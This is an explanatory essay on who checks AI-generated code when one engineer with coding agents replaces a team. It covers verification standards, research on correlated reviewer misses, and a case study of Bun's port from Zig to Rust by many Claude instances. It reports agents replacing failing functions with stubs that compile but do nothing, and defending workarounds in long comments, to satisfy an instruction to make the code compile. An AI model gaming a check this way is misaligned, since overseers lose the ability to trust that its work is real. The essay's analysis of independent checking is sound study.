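# Who checks AI-generated work when one person with a language model replaces a team

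## What is a second check for, and what changes when one person works with a model?

In engineering, a second check is an examination of work by someone other than the person who made it. Colleagues read one another's drawings and code, testers try to break what designers have built, and in riskier fields an outside assessor must approve the product before it goes into service. The practice became formal in software in 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM described the code inspection, in which a group meets to read code line by line. Many companies have since switched to a lighter process in which one or two colleagues read each change on screen.

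A coding agent is a large language model running in a loop that lets it read and edit files, run commands and tests, and try again when something fails. One person directing a coding agent can now produce what a team used to, but the team also checked the work. Those checks now fall to that one person, other models or automated tests, and engineers disagree sharply about whether these are good enough.

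### One change, from request to release

In one invented example, a pump lifts water from a well into a tank, and software in its controller turns the pump on and off. Sometimes the well runs dry, the pump keeps running without water, and its seals burn out. The site operator wants the controller to stop the pump when the well runs dry.

The European standard for railway software, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), lists the roles such a change passes through. The standard doesn't cover pump controllers, but the roles apply to them well enough. A requirements manager talks to the operator and writes down what the software must do: if the flow meter reads zero for five seconds while the pump is running, stop the pump and raise an alarm. That sentence goes into the specification, which states what the work must do and is used to check it. A designer works out how the controller will do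 this and what should happen if the flow meter fails. An implementer turns the design into code.

In everyday software work, the implementer then opens a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues review before anyone merges it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine: the implementer or a tool picks the reviewers, the reviewers comment on particular lines, the implementer revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round.

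A tester writes test cases from the requirement, runs them and records every deviation. In safety-related projects, CENELEC bars whoever specified, designed or wrote a component from being its tester. A verifier checks whether the reviews and tests provide evidence that the software meets the specification. A validator checks whether the specification suits the place where the pump will run, and nobody may release the software without the validator's authorization. An assessor from outside the project team separately judges whether the result is fit for use. The project manager is responsible for delivery.

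Verification means checking that the work meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification meets the real need. People often confuse the two, but the pump shows the difference. Suppose it needs eight seconds after every start to draw water up to the flow meter. Software that follows the specification will shut the pump down five seconds after each start, and the tank will slowly empty. The software will still pass every test drawn from the specification, so someone will find the fault only if they know the site or think to ask where the five seconds came from.

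Faults of this sort have often caused control systems to fail. HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, analyzes incidents in which such systems failed. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the primary causes of 34 of them. Inadequate specification accounted for 44%, changes after commissioning for 20%, and design and implementation for only 15%. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, though HSE judged its findings still valid when it reissued the booklet. Late changes like the one to the pump deserve particular suspicion. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), from the US Food and Drug Administration, attributes 242 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software. Of those, 192 were caused by defects introduced by changes made after the product was first produced and distributed.

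### Who fills the roles when one person works with a model

When one engineer makes the same change with a coding agent, the engineer types the request and the agent does most of the rest. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes a typical run in which one agent turns the specification into code, writes the tests, decides what results they should give, diagnoses any failures, fixes the code and declares the job done.

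| Job | In a team | One person with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Write the requirement | Requirements manager | The person, in a prompt; the model fills in what the prompt leaves open |
| Design | Designer | The model |
| Write the code | Implementer | The model |
| Review the change | One or more colleagues | The person, a model, or nobody |
| Test | Tester | The model, against expected results that it also wrote |
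| Check the evidence against the specification | Verifier | The person, often from the model's own report |
| Check the specification against the real need, authorize release | Validator | The person |
| Judge fitness from outside the project | Assessor | Nobody, unless a customer or regulator insists |
| Answer for delivery | Project manager | The person |

Some of this merging is harmless. CENELEC lets one person be requirements manager, designer and implementer at once. At the standard's lowest integrity level, two people could hold every role between them, provided that one made the thing and the other checked it. The rules get stricter as the danger rises. The number of people therefore matters less than which roles each person combines. CENELEC does not allow the person who wrote the requirement to validate it at any level, and the lone engineer does both. The agent both implements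 and tests the same component, which CENELEC rules out for safety-related software.

Sion and April put the trouble in symbols. Write R for what the operator needs, S for the specification, W for assumptions about the surroundings and P for the program. A sound project needs two things to hold:

- P ⊨ S: the program satisfies the specification.
- S ∧ W ⊨ R: the specification, together with the assumptions, delivers what the operator needs.

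Verification deals with the first line. In the pump example, W includes the unstated assumption that water reaches the flow meter within five seconds of the pump starting. That assumption is false, so the second line fails, and no work on the first line can fix it.

The first line can also fail without any test failing, because an agent writes both the code and the tests from its own reading of S. Suppose the engineer meant "zero for five seconds" as five seconds in a row, but the agent takes it to mean five seconds added up over the day. The agent writes a counter that never resets and a test that checks that it never resets, so everything passes. A tester working only from the requirement might have misread it too, but would have had to make the same mistake independently. Even if the agent reads S correctly, it may test only some of the behavior it got right, and a later change can then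 break the rest without any test failing.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

A separate tester provides an independent check, meaning one made by someone or something that does not share the author's assumptions, interests or likely mistakes. The FDA says that "self-validation is extremely difficult." CENELEC wants independent checks because people in different roles should be less likely to share misconceptions, and because those who judge whether a product is acceptable should be free of pressure from peers, supervisors and commercial gain.

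IEEE 1012, the general standard for verification and validation from the professional body IEEE (2025), distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. NASA's *IV&V Surveillance* and the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, which examined Space Shuttle software, explain what each requires.

Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. For the pump, they would find out for themselves how long it takes to draw water. The National Academies also want checkers to use their own tools, or to run extra tests on any tool they share with the developers, in case it masks an error. That advice predates language models, but it also applies to an engineer who uses one model to write, test and review, because all three steps then share a tool.

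Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to another organization, choose what to examine and how, and report their findings without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so nobody on the project can end an awkward investigation by cutting its funding.

Few projects have all of this. The National Academies give the US Navy's Trident submarine program as an example of the full form, with one naval laboratory writing software and a separate one checking it. At the other extreme, they describe an "embedded" team that works beside the developers, shares their checklists and reports to the same level of management. Such a team risks approving a faulty group decision without noticing. But the US Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the further the checkers were from the daily work, the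 longer their findings took to reach it.

By this measure, the colleague who approves a pull request is barely independent, because reviewer and author usually have the same manager, deadline and budget. The reviewer brings a fresh reading by a person who did not write the code. Any replacement has to be at least as good as that, but it does not have to match a second naval laboratory.

Sion and April adapt the three kinds of independence to agents. Technical independence means that the checking agent must not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and may run on a different model. Managerial independence means that the builder's own loop must not start, configure or stop the checker. They replace financial independence with independence of incentives, meaning that the checker is not rewarded for the builder's success. An engineer working alone can get some technical independence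 by opening a new session and pasting in only the requirement and the code. The other two kinds are harder to get, because the same engineer decides what the checker sees, which of its objections count and when to stop asking. An employer could change that by letting another department run the checker and giving it the power to block a release.

### What reviewers do besides finding faults

Code review does more than catch defects, so comparing a colleague with a model takes more than counting the defects each finds. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird studied what developers at Microsoft wanted from review. They watched and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by hand. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, and improving the code in other ways,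 such as making it easier to read, was the top motive for 39%. Fewer put alternative solutions, shared knowledge, team awareness or shared ownership first, though shared knowledge and team awareness came up repeatedly in the interviews. In the comments, however, proposed improvements (29%) were more common than defects (14%). Comments are a poor measure of the social benefits, because a colleague who reads a change and learns from it may write nothing.

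The second most common type of comment was an attempt to understand the change, and several interviewees said the hardest part of reviewing was finding out the reason for it. In the pump example, a reviewer might ask "why five seconds?" The code is correct, so this question is validation, done informally by someone who was only supposed to read a diff, and asking it takes little effort compared with dealing with an empty tank.

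AI-written code seems to have made this part of the job larger. In Newman and colleagues' survey of 322 developers at a large software company, 56% agreed that they now spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), about 38% of reviewers' answers described AI-written pull requests as lacking background that a human author would have had, such as business context or the history of the design, so the reviewer had to ask for it. Both findings are based on self-reports.

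Review also spreads knowledge. One manager told Bacchelli and Bird that it grooms "backup developers" for code that only one or two experts understand. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from what practitioners write about review, proposes that careful reading builds shared ownership and that automated review undermines it. Half of Newman and colleagues' respondents agreed that review has become less valuable for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed. By contrast, Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that an agent can write explanations and summaries for every merge more reliably than a busy colleague would, though he grants that informal two-way conversation may suffer. A one-person project has no colleague to learn from the review, so if the engineer doesn't understand the agent's code, nobody does.

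A reviewer who approves a change also takes on a share of the responsibility for it. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) describes review as a way of distributing responsibility in a team and notes that tools "cannot themselves bear responsibility". In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) reports from earlier research that developers want AI to flag risky changes and handle routine checks, but not to merge code by itself or take final accountability.

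### The two proposed substitutes

One proposal is self-review, in which the person who asked for the work reads and tests what the model produced. An engineer reviewing a model's code has one advantage over an author rereading a draft, because the engineer did not write the code and can read it as an outsider would. But the engineer did write the requirement. To replace a colleague's review, self-review would have to catch the faults in the code that a colleague would have caught, and keep up with the speed at which the model produces it. The engineer would also have to question a requirement that seemed obvious when typing it, and hold back a release they had promised to deliver.

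The other proposal is to have a model reviewer do the reading, meaning a language model asked to judge work, whether a person or a model produced it. Monperrus argues that agents can already serve every goal of code review at lower cost, so one agent should write the code, an independent agent should review it, and people should step in only when an agent flags uncertainty or the risk crosses a set threshold. Some companies have gone further. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans", and contrast it with the guidelines of OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, an open-source operating system project, which both require human review of every pull request.

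Monperrus also argues that people who read agent-written code end up rubber-stamping it, because it looks plausible and real scrutiny takes too much effort. The paper cited for this dates from 2015, before coding agents existed, so the claim remains a conjecture in Monperrus's argument. If it is true, it counts against self-review at least as much as against review by colleagues.

To replace a colleague, a model reviewer would need to have no more missed defects (real faults that a reviewer passes) than the colleague. It would also need to keep false rejections (correct work marked as faulty) few enough that the engineer didn't soon learn to ignore it. And its mistakes would have to differ from the builder's. Monperrus concedes that a model may overlook the weaknesses that models in its own family tend to write, and suggests running several different reviewers and requiring them to agree.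 That helps only to the extent that the reviewers don't all miss the same things. A model reviewer would also need some way to find out about the eight seconds, which appear in neither the code nor the specification.

Someone would still have to take responsibility. Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, where the law requires a named person to answer for the result. In a one-person project, that person is also the one who asked for the change.

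## How well does checking by several people work?

People miss many defects when they review one another's work, so a model reviewer can be far from perfect and still match them. It is hard to say how many they miss, because researchers have measured very different kinds of review and nobody knows how many defects a real program contains.

### What inspections and tests catch

The most thorough kind of human review is the formal inspection that Fagan describes in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. He recommends a team of about four: the designer, the coder, a tester, and a moderator who preferably comes from an unrelated project. Each member studies the material alone before the meeting. At the meeting, one member talks the others through every piece of logic and every branch, and the group looks for errors without discussing how to fix them. The moderator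 then makes sure that each error gets fixed. Sessions last no more than two hours, because teams find fewer errors after that.

Fagan's planning rates for inspecting systems code are 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 lines an hour for the meeting. At those rates, four people would spend nearly 60 person-hours on a thousand lines before fixing any errors. Fagan also considered the case where one person designs, codes and tests a program. He said two other programmers should then join the inspection, one in the coder's role and one in the tester's.

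In 1975 the insurer Aetna tried inspections on a program of 4,439 statements that two programmers had written. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing and preparation for the acceptance test found another eight, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none. The inspections had caught 82% of all the errors found. About half of the errors they caught were logic errors, mostly things the programmers had left out.

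The 82% figure comes from a single small program, and Fagan warned that IBM's own results, which came from operating systems, would not represent every situation. The inspectors also went first and could find any of the errors, while the testers could find only those the inspectors had missed, so the figure doesn't show that inspection is four or five times as good as testing.

Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, gives broader figures. In Jones's 2008 research, cited in LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026), formal inspections found 60–65% of latent defects and most forms of testing found around 30%. Jones gives a similar rule of thumb in *Estimating Software Costs* (2007), that inspections are about twice as effective as any known form of testing. The exact figures vary between publications. In *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, Jones puts most forms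 of testing below 35% and says that all tests together seldom exceed 85%. In a later paper, PPI's *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (2021), Jones puts most testing below 50% and inspections above 65%, often above 85%.

These percentages also depend on when the counting stops. Jones divides the number of defects the developers found by the total that they and their customers had found by 90 days after release. If the developers found 90 and the customers reported 10, the percentage is 90%. Defects that nobody has found by then don't count, so the true share is probably lower. The figures for inspections describe a group that prepares beforehand and reads slowly. A colleague who reads a pull request on screen between meetings probably catches less.

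Researchers can avoid the counting problem by planting faults themselves, so that they know how many there are. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses data from an experiment in which computer science students verified two simulated railway signalling programs. Each program contained eight faults of kinds the researchers had seen at real signalling contractors. The 27 students trained to check the code each missed 43% of the faults on average, and the 36 trained to test what the program did each missed 48%. Professionals might well do better than students.

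Few people would trust a single reviewer who misses four defects in ten, but several reviewers together might miss far fewer. If reviewers each catch 65% of defects, two would both miss about 12% (0.35 × 0.35), and three would all miss about 4%. These figures assume that one reviewer's misses are unrelated to another's.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers have made the same assumption about programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions on the same input and takes the majority answer. Suppose three versions each fail once in a thousand runs. If their failures are unrelated, two or more will fail together only about three times in a million runs. Airbus took a similar approach on its A310 aircraft, using two programs to control the slats and flaps and disconnecting the system if the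 programs disagree by too much. The method was always expensive, but *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models have made extra versions cheap.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote their own version of a simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed, and they told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each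 student, before it entered the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further tests and compared the answers with those of a twenty-eighth program that they had good reason to trust. Six programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two of the tests, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

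Several students made the same mistakes without copying one another. The common failures that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the case of 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in others.

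Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper does show that the experiment had limits. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, the programs were no longer than about a thousand lines, and all of them solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that extra versions help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless.

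Knight and Leveson worked out the results for every possible group of three programs voting by majority. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as the single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so an engineer with just one group could not count on getting the average improvement.

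The experiment is relevant to review even though the students wrote programs rather than reviewing them, because a reviewer who doesn't think of the 180-degree case won't notice that the author forgot it. Coding agents seem to have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites two recent repeats of the experiment with agents, both of which found substantial shared failures.

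### Why similar reviewers miss the same defects

Programmers who never speak to each other should still tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) made this argument in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, where θ is the share of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues later applied the same reasoning to finding faults, with θ as the chance that a reviewer misses a given defect.

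Suppose two reviewers have similar skills and work separately. If a particular defect has a miss chance of θ, the chance that both of them miss it is θ × θ, or θ². The share of all defects that both miss is the average of θ² over the defects, which mathematicians write as E[θ²]. A single reviewer misses the average of θ, written E[θ]. Anyone assuming independence would square that average and expect the pair to miss (E[θ])². The difference between the two is, by definition, the variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty varies from one defect to another:

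E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

On average, two similar reviewers catch no more defects than they would if their misses were independent, because the variance in how hard defects are to find can't be negative. They catch as many only if every defect is equally hard to find, which is unlikely in any real program.

Suppose a program has 100 defects, of which 80 are easy to find and 20 are hard. A reviewer has a 10% chance of missing each easy defect and a 60% chance of missing each hard one.

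- One reviewer misses 80 × 0.1 = 8 easy defects and 20 × 0.6 = 12 hard ones, which makes 20 in all, or 20%.
- If the misses were independent, two reviewers would both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.
- In fact they both miss 80 × 0.01 = 0.8 easy defects and 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 hard ones, or 8% of the total.

The extra four percentage points are the variance in the chance of missing each defect. A second reviewer still helps a lot, cutting the missed defects from 20 to 8. But nine-tenths of the defects that both reviewers miss are hard ones, and adding more reviewers of the same kind reduces that number only slowly. A third reviewer would still leave 4.4 defects, compared with fewer than one if the reviewers' misses were independent.

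A randomly chosen defect has a 20% chance of being hard, but one that the first reviewer missed has a 60% chance, because 12 of that reviewer's 20 misses were hard. The second reviewer will therefore miss such a defect 40% of the time instead of the usual 20%. This happens even though the reviewers haven't copied or talked to each other, because the first reviewer has already caught most of the easy defects.

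### Why a different kind of reviewer helps more

So far both reviewers find the same things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to people who use different methods and so have trouble in different places. If θ_A is the chance that one kind of reviewer misses a defect and θ_B is the chance for the other kind, the share that both miss is:

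E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when both checkers find the same defects hard. It is negative when the defects that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than it would if their misses were independent.

Suppose the reviewer in the example reads code, and a tester joins in who misses 22.5% of the easy defects but only 10% of the hard ones. By themselves, the tester and the code reader are equally good, because the tester misses 18 easy defects and 2 hard ones, again 20%. Together they are far better than two code readers:

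| Pair | Easy defects both miss | Hard defects both miss | Total out of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two code readers | 0.8 | 7.2 | 8 |
| Two testers | 4.05 | 0.2 | 4.25 |
| One code reader and one tester | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 |

The numbers are invented, but the railway experiment shows the same pattern in real data. In one of its two programs, testers missed one planted fault 94% of the time, while code checkers missed it 15% of the time. Code checkers missed another fault 81% of the time, while testers missed it 28% of the time. Littlewood and colleagues calculated from such figures that two code checkers working separately would both miss 25.3% of that program's faults, and two testers would both miss 32.9%. A code checker and a tester would both miss only 17.9%, less than the 21.7% expected if their misses were independent.

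In the other program, code checkers and testers tended slightly to have trouble with the same faults. A pair with one of each missed 19.9% of faults, slightly more than the 19.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two code checkers missed 23.5%, and two testers missed 28.2%.

Testers did worse than code readers in both programs, but a code reader gained more from a tester's help than from another code reader's. So a team that already has a good code reader may gain more from a mediocre reviewer who misses different errors than from a second good code reader. A reviewer who is bad enough still adds little, even if they work very differently.

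Littlewood and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if two applications of one method would leave as many faults as two applications of the other, using each method once is better than using either twice. A project could give testers more time until the two methods were about equally effective, then split the work between the methods.

To use the model on a real project, someone has to estimate how often each kind of reviewer misses each kind of defect. This is nearly hopeless for N-version programming, because it would take many separately written versions of the same program. It is more practical for review, because a company can plant known faults and see who finds them, though the results may not carry over to a program with different faults. Defect counts also ignore differences in importance. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a third of the faults in a large set of problem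 reports from IBM systems would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. A reviewer who found dozens of these would score well but barely improve reliability.

### How a second checker can weaken the first

The calculations above assume that reviewers work just as carefully when they know somebody else is checking too. But people may do less when others share the duty, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. An author may submit rougher work because a reviewer will read it, and the reviewer may skim because the author is careful and the testers come next.

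If both reviewers relax, the benefit of having two can disappear. In the earlier example, if each code reader now misses 30% of the 80 easy defects and 80% of the 20 hard ones because the other is there, each misses 40% overall. Together they miss 80 × 0.09 = 7.2 easy defects and 20 × 0.64 = 12.8 hard ones, or 20% of the total. One careful reader working alone would have missed the same number, and the company would have paid for one review instead of two.

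Some early advocates of N-version programming argued that relying on multiple versions could save money. As Knight and Leveson describe the argument, each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because voting would make up the difference. There was even a proposal to buy software by mail order from hobbyists. Others suggested running two versions on large numbers of cases and treating an answer as correct whenever they agreed, without working out what it should have been. This test would miss a mistake that both programmers made, such as forgetting the 180-degree case.

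A reviewer can also lose independence by seeing someone else's answer first. Suppose two nurses are checking a dose of medicine. If one reads out "five milligrams" before the other looks at the label, the second nurse expects a five and may see one that isn't there. Ghanem similarly says that people who check a model's work lose their independence if they read its answer before forming their own view.

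Several of Fagan's inspection rules would help keep reviewers from relying on one another. Inspectors study the material alone before they meet, each has a set role, and the moderator must make sure someone deals with every issue. A pull request that lists three reviewers and needs one approval has none of these safeguards. Each reviewer can reasonably assume that another will read it properly, and anyone who opens it late will see the earlier comments before reviewing it. Rotating or adding reviewers doesn't fix this unless someone also decides who is responsible for reading what.

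However, keeping people apart also limits communication that could prevent mistakes. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 airliner because the method would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing regarded this communication as an important defense against mistakes in the requirements. Two separate teams working from the pump specification would both have written software that stops the pump after five seconds, so comparing their programs would not have exposed an error in the specification.

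## What happened when one engineer and a model did a team's work?

Bun is a toolkit for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, directed up to 64 instances of the language model Claude at once to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. The job took 11 days. Sumner estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year.

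Anthropic, which makes Claude, has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Sumner. Its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun, and Sumner used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for the project. He therefore had strong reasons to want the project to succeed, and most of the public information about how he checked the work comes from his own account. However, the code is public, and some critics have examined it themselves.

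### A translation that should change nothing

Before the port, Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In Zig, programmers decide when to free each block of memory. Bun's developers kept finding places where the program freed memory too early, freed it twice or never freed it, which caused crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could cause the first two errors, and Rust frees most memory automatically.

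Sumner wanted these benefits without changing what Bun did, so he asked for a nearly mechanical translation and left improvements for later. The old Bun's behavior therefore served as an unusually complete specification for the new one.

He also translated everything at once, because porting piece by piece would have required temporary code to connect the two languages. In his experience, such code was more trouble than it was worth.

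### From the porting guide to the compiler

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the answers into a porting guide, which ran to about 600 lines, according to Gergely in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Among other rules, the guide bans several popular Rust libraries and requires agents to leave a note wherever they had to restructure the code. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and two reviewing agents challenged each answer. Another round of review checked for conflicts between the guide and these answers, and Sumner read both himself. A mistake at this stage could have spread to hundreds of files.

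Sumner then tried the process on three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The full run failed within about two minutes because the agents shared a working copy of the code and some of them used commands that hid or erased the others' work. He had those commands banned and split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

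The reviewers carried out what Sumner calls adversarial review, in which a model has to assume that the work is wrong and find out how. He argues that whoever wrote the code, human or model, leans toward getting it accepted. Each reviewer therefore worked in a separate session and saw only the diff, the list of changed lines, with none of the implementer's reasoning. (He also describes reviewers comparing Rust files with the Zig originals, so some of them must have seen more than that.)

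In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection and immediately freed the connection's memory, but the library doesn't close the connection until a moment later. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. The move to Rust was meant to prevent this kind of bug, but the code compiled and looked plausible. A reviewer spotted the problem and supplied a fix.

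Sumner says the reviewers caught many bugs, but he doesn't say how many or how often they rejected correct code, so his account doesn't show how good they were. Both reviewers were the same model as the implementer, so they may have shared some of its blind spots.

When the agents had translated everything, none of it worked. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents divided them up, again with two reviewers for each set of fixes. Some agents took the instruction to get the code to compile too literally and replaced functions that had errors with stubs, empty stand-ins that compile but don't do the job. Others wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner, who was watching the output, told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He says the problem stopped within a few hours.

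A compiler is a good independent check in some respects, because its result doesn't depend on the author's assumptions or arguments. But it checks only whether the code follows the rules of the language, and a stub can pass that check. A person who knew what the instruction was for had to spot that the agents had satisfied it in the wrong way.

### Over a million assertions and one human reader

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run against both the Zig and the Rust versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing 1,386,826 assertions, each of which compares a result with the expected one. The agents doing the port didn't choose the expected results, unlike a coding agent that writes its own tests.

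At first, 972 test files failed on the shared test servers. Two days later only 23 did, and on May 14 every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he checked that the tests were really running. He tried several commands by hand and then merged the code.

The merge added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner reports "manually reading a lot of the code" with the Zig and Rust versions side by side, but doesn't say how much. At the 150 lines an hour that Fagan recommended for inspection meetings, someone reading around the clock for all 11 days would have covered about 4% of it. A familiar program in a new language is quicker to read than unfamiliar code, but he can't have read most of it carefully.

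He spent much of his effort checking whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the Zig and the Rust and enforcing the guides. When he found a fault, he preferred to change the instructions that had produced it and let the agents redo the work, since the same fault probably existed in other files. This is more like managing a production line than reviewing a pull request. It can correct a common mistake in hundreds of places, but the manager may never notice a fault that occurs only once.

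### The faults that got through

By July 8, Bun's developers had fixed all 19 known regressions, which were things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. Sumner says most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One of them involved an assertion inside the program itself. Programmers use these to state something that ought to be true at that point, so that the program stops if it isn't. In simplified form, the Zig code and its translation looked like this:

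- Zig: `assert(add_file() == expected_position)`
- Rust: `debug_assert!(add_file() == expected_position)`

Both lines add a file to a list and check that it is in the right place. The Zig line adds the file in every version of Bun. Rust's `debug_assert!` runs only in debug builds, the slower versions that developers use to find mistakes. In the release builds that users get, the compiler removes the whole line, including the instruction to add the file.

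It is as if the person who checks each morning that the pump's alarm is on also switches it on. If the company drops the check to save time, no one switches on the alarm.

The missing file was part of the feature that updates a web page while a developer edits its code. In some projects that used React, a popular library for building web pages, these updates now failed with an error message.

Sumner doesn't say why both reviewers approved the line. A reviewer comparing the two versions would have seen an almost perfect match, and one looking only at the Rust would have seen an ordinary assertion, unless they knew that the function inside it also changed something. A third reviewer working in the same way might well have missed the error too.

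The tests could miss it for a different reason. A debug build still added the file, and everything worked. A test could catch the fault only if it used a release build, ran a project of the right kind with React, and then triggered an update that needed the missing file, so even a million assertions might not catch it.

Sumner describes three more of the regressions in detail:

| What Bun was handling | Zig version | Rust version | What users saw |
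|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a two-byte encoding, with one byte left over | Ignored the extra byte | Treated it as a fatal error | Bun crashed |
| Its internal list of long file names | Had room for 8.4 million | Had room for 270,272 | Bun crashed on some real projects |
| Color codes in messages | Processed them before inserting package names | Processed them afterward | The package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

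The file-name limit is the most worrying of these faults for anyone relying on model reviewers, because a comment in the code labeled it. An agent had set the limit to 64, where the Zig code had 2,048, and had written that the number was a stand-in until a later phase. It was still there when Sumner merged the code, although two reviewers were supposed to have read every line.

Nineteen is a small number for a program of this size, but nobody knows the total number of faults the port introduced, so the rate of missed defects can't be calculated. The count also dates from before the stable release, when far fewer people had tried the new version.

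### From the merge to version 1.4

Sumner had said that merging the code did not mean it was ready to release. The developers put it into test versions, and from June 17 Claude Code also ran on it. According to Sumner, hardly anyone noticed the change. Prisma, a database company, tested the port on problems it had run into with the old version, including memory leaks, and reported that the port handled them perfectly.

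The checking continued during these months, with 11 rounds of review by an Anthropic security tool. The developers also set up round-the-clock fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software huge numbers of varied inputs to find ones that crash it. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 pull requests, which Claude wrote and people reviewed.

Version 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, came out on August 20, 98 days after the merge. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3 and 1,517 more passing tests from the suite of Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. By October 10 the developers had released version 1.4.3, which fixed another 166 issues (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.3*). Neither count of fixed issues separates faults that the port introduced from older ones.

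In July, Sumner counted 128 reproducible bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version had fixed. One memory leak wasted about 3 MB every time a program used Bun to package a project. After 2,000 rounds of packaging, the Zig version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version 609 MB. Some of these improvements came from work the developers did after the port, so the figures don't show what translation alone achieved.

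### What the critics said

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, published an angry response the day after Sumner's post. His foundation used to receive $60,000 a year from Bun, and the two projects had fallen out over Bun's programming practices well before the port. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) calls the result a million lines of "unreviewed slop", though he admits he hadn't thought the technology could do it.

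Calling the code "unreviewed" is largely right if only a person's review counts, but a model did review it. Kelley makes a better point when he asks why, if the tests were good enough to rely on for a million new lines, they had let through so many bugs in the Zig code. All 19 regressions got past the tests, which supports him. But this time the tests only had to show that the Rust version did what the Zig version did, while the compiler dealt with many of the memory errors they had been missing.

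Sumner's post says Bun's developers fuzzed the Zig version around the clock. Kelley also accuses Sumner of inventing this claim, saying Bun's developers had told Zig's developers in calls that they weren't fuzzing anything. Neither post provides enough evidence to decide between the two accounts.

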